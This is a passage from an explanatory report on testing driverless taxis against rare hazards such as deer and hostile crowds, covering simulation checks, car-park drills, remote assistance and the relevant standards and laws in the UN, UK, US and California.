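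The last check compares simulated outcomes with real ones. For example, simulated human drivers who meet deer on simulated Wisconsin roads in November should crash about as often as real drivers do there. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because two errors can cancel out. If the simulated deer are too easy to see and the simulated drivers react too slowly, the number of crashes could still be right.

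A simulator that fails some of these checks can still help engineers find faults. If a simulated car hits a deer that behaves implausibly, engineers can look at the crash and decide whether a real deer could do the same. But to claim that crashes are rare, they need the simulated deer to behave realistically.

### Testing for an attack

These methods work less well for attacks than for deer. Accelerated testing requires an estimate of how often each event happens in ordinary traffic, and no one has a meaningful rate for shootings at taxis. Attackers can also learn how a car responds. If riders discover that it drives off whenever someone hits two windows, people who want to stop it will discover this too. The average result over many simulated attackers therefore matters less than the result against the worst one. A search for failures is more suitable because it can look for the behaviour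 that traps the car longest without an estimate of how common that behaviour is.

The tests described so far barely cover attacks on the car. Feng and colleagues simulated hostile drivers but not hostile people on foot. The scenes that Waymo published include fire, floods and wild animals but no attack on the car. The closest category in Xu and colleagues' selection rules is pedestrians who perform "unsafe maneuvers specific to the autonomous vehicle", which could include people who step out to tease the car.

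Much of what riders need could be tested in a car park. Actors could surround a stationary taxi and beat on it with padded gloves, while others played bystanders and riders. Engineers would record how long the car took to alert staff, whether it detected a gap and left through it, and how close it came to the bystanders. They could also play recordings of gunshots, fireworks and slammed doors near the microphones and count how often the car misidentified them. Falling objects are better tested with simulation and foam blocks. None of these tests requires new technology, and the one with the surrounded taxi would have been relevant to both Doug Fulop and Sherman Watson.

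Such a test should include the remote staff. Koopman argues that remote assistants are essential to safety, and that when a car encounters something new, it has to detect that it needs help. The assistant then has to understand the scene, perhaps by reviewing what led up to it, and have enough time and control to resolve it without making a mistake that the car can't catch. A test of the software alone would have missed the company policy that kept staff from moving Fulop's taxi. Koopman also wants companies to prepare for many cars requesting help at once, in a hurricane or an earthquake as well as a power cut. Companies could rehearse this by sending their staff a few hundred simulated requests on a quiet night.

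### What standards and laws ask for

The main standards set out how companies should organise their testing but leave most of the pass marks to them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused when nothing in the car is broken but its design can't cope with the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker has to make known hazardous scenarios, such as a deer at dusk, acceptably safe, and look for unknown ones until it can argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much is still unknown, but it doesn't separate dangerous unknown scenarios from harmless ones.

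To meet UL 4600, a company must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe. Philip Koopman is the standard's primary author, according to *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), which he gave to a committee of the US Congress. The standard doesn't require a set mileage or a driving test. This makes it flexible enough to cover animals, attacks and blocked ambulances, but how well it covers them depends on what the company includes in its argument and how hard the assessor challenges it.

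The United Nations forum for vehicle rules prepared a global regulation on automated driving for adoption in June 2026. The draft goes well beyond the motorway rules of Regulation 157. It combines an audit of how a company manages safety, a safety case, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring once the cars are in service. The monitoring matters most for rare hazards, because many of them will appear only after approval.

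Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. To apply this standard, a tester would have to decide how fast a careful driver goes past a field at dusk, which the Act doesn't specify. British law already requires drivers to stop if their car injures a dog, horse, cow, sheep, pig, goat, donkey or mule, but the list doesn't include cats or deer. If the car has no driver, this duty would have to fall on the operator.

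In the United States, carmakers have long certified that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA has acted on automated driving mainly after problems arise, through crash reports, investigations and recalls, such as the 2026 recalls of Waymo's software. Its 2024 rule requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking that works for pedestrians by day and at night. The rule's tests use human dummies but no animal dummies.

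California goes further on emergencies and rider safety. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, companies must give emergency services a dedicated telephone line and fit their driverless cars with a two-way voice link for officials at the scene. If an official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A city could time this in a drill before a real emergency. The California Public Utilities Commission also requires driverless taxi companies to have a passenger safety plan that covers how they would respond to hostile people, but it lets each company decide how soon a car should try to get its riders away.
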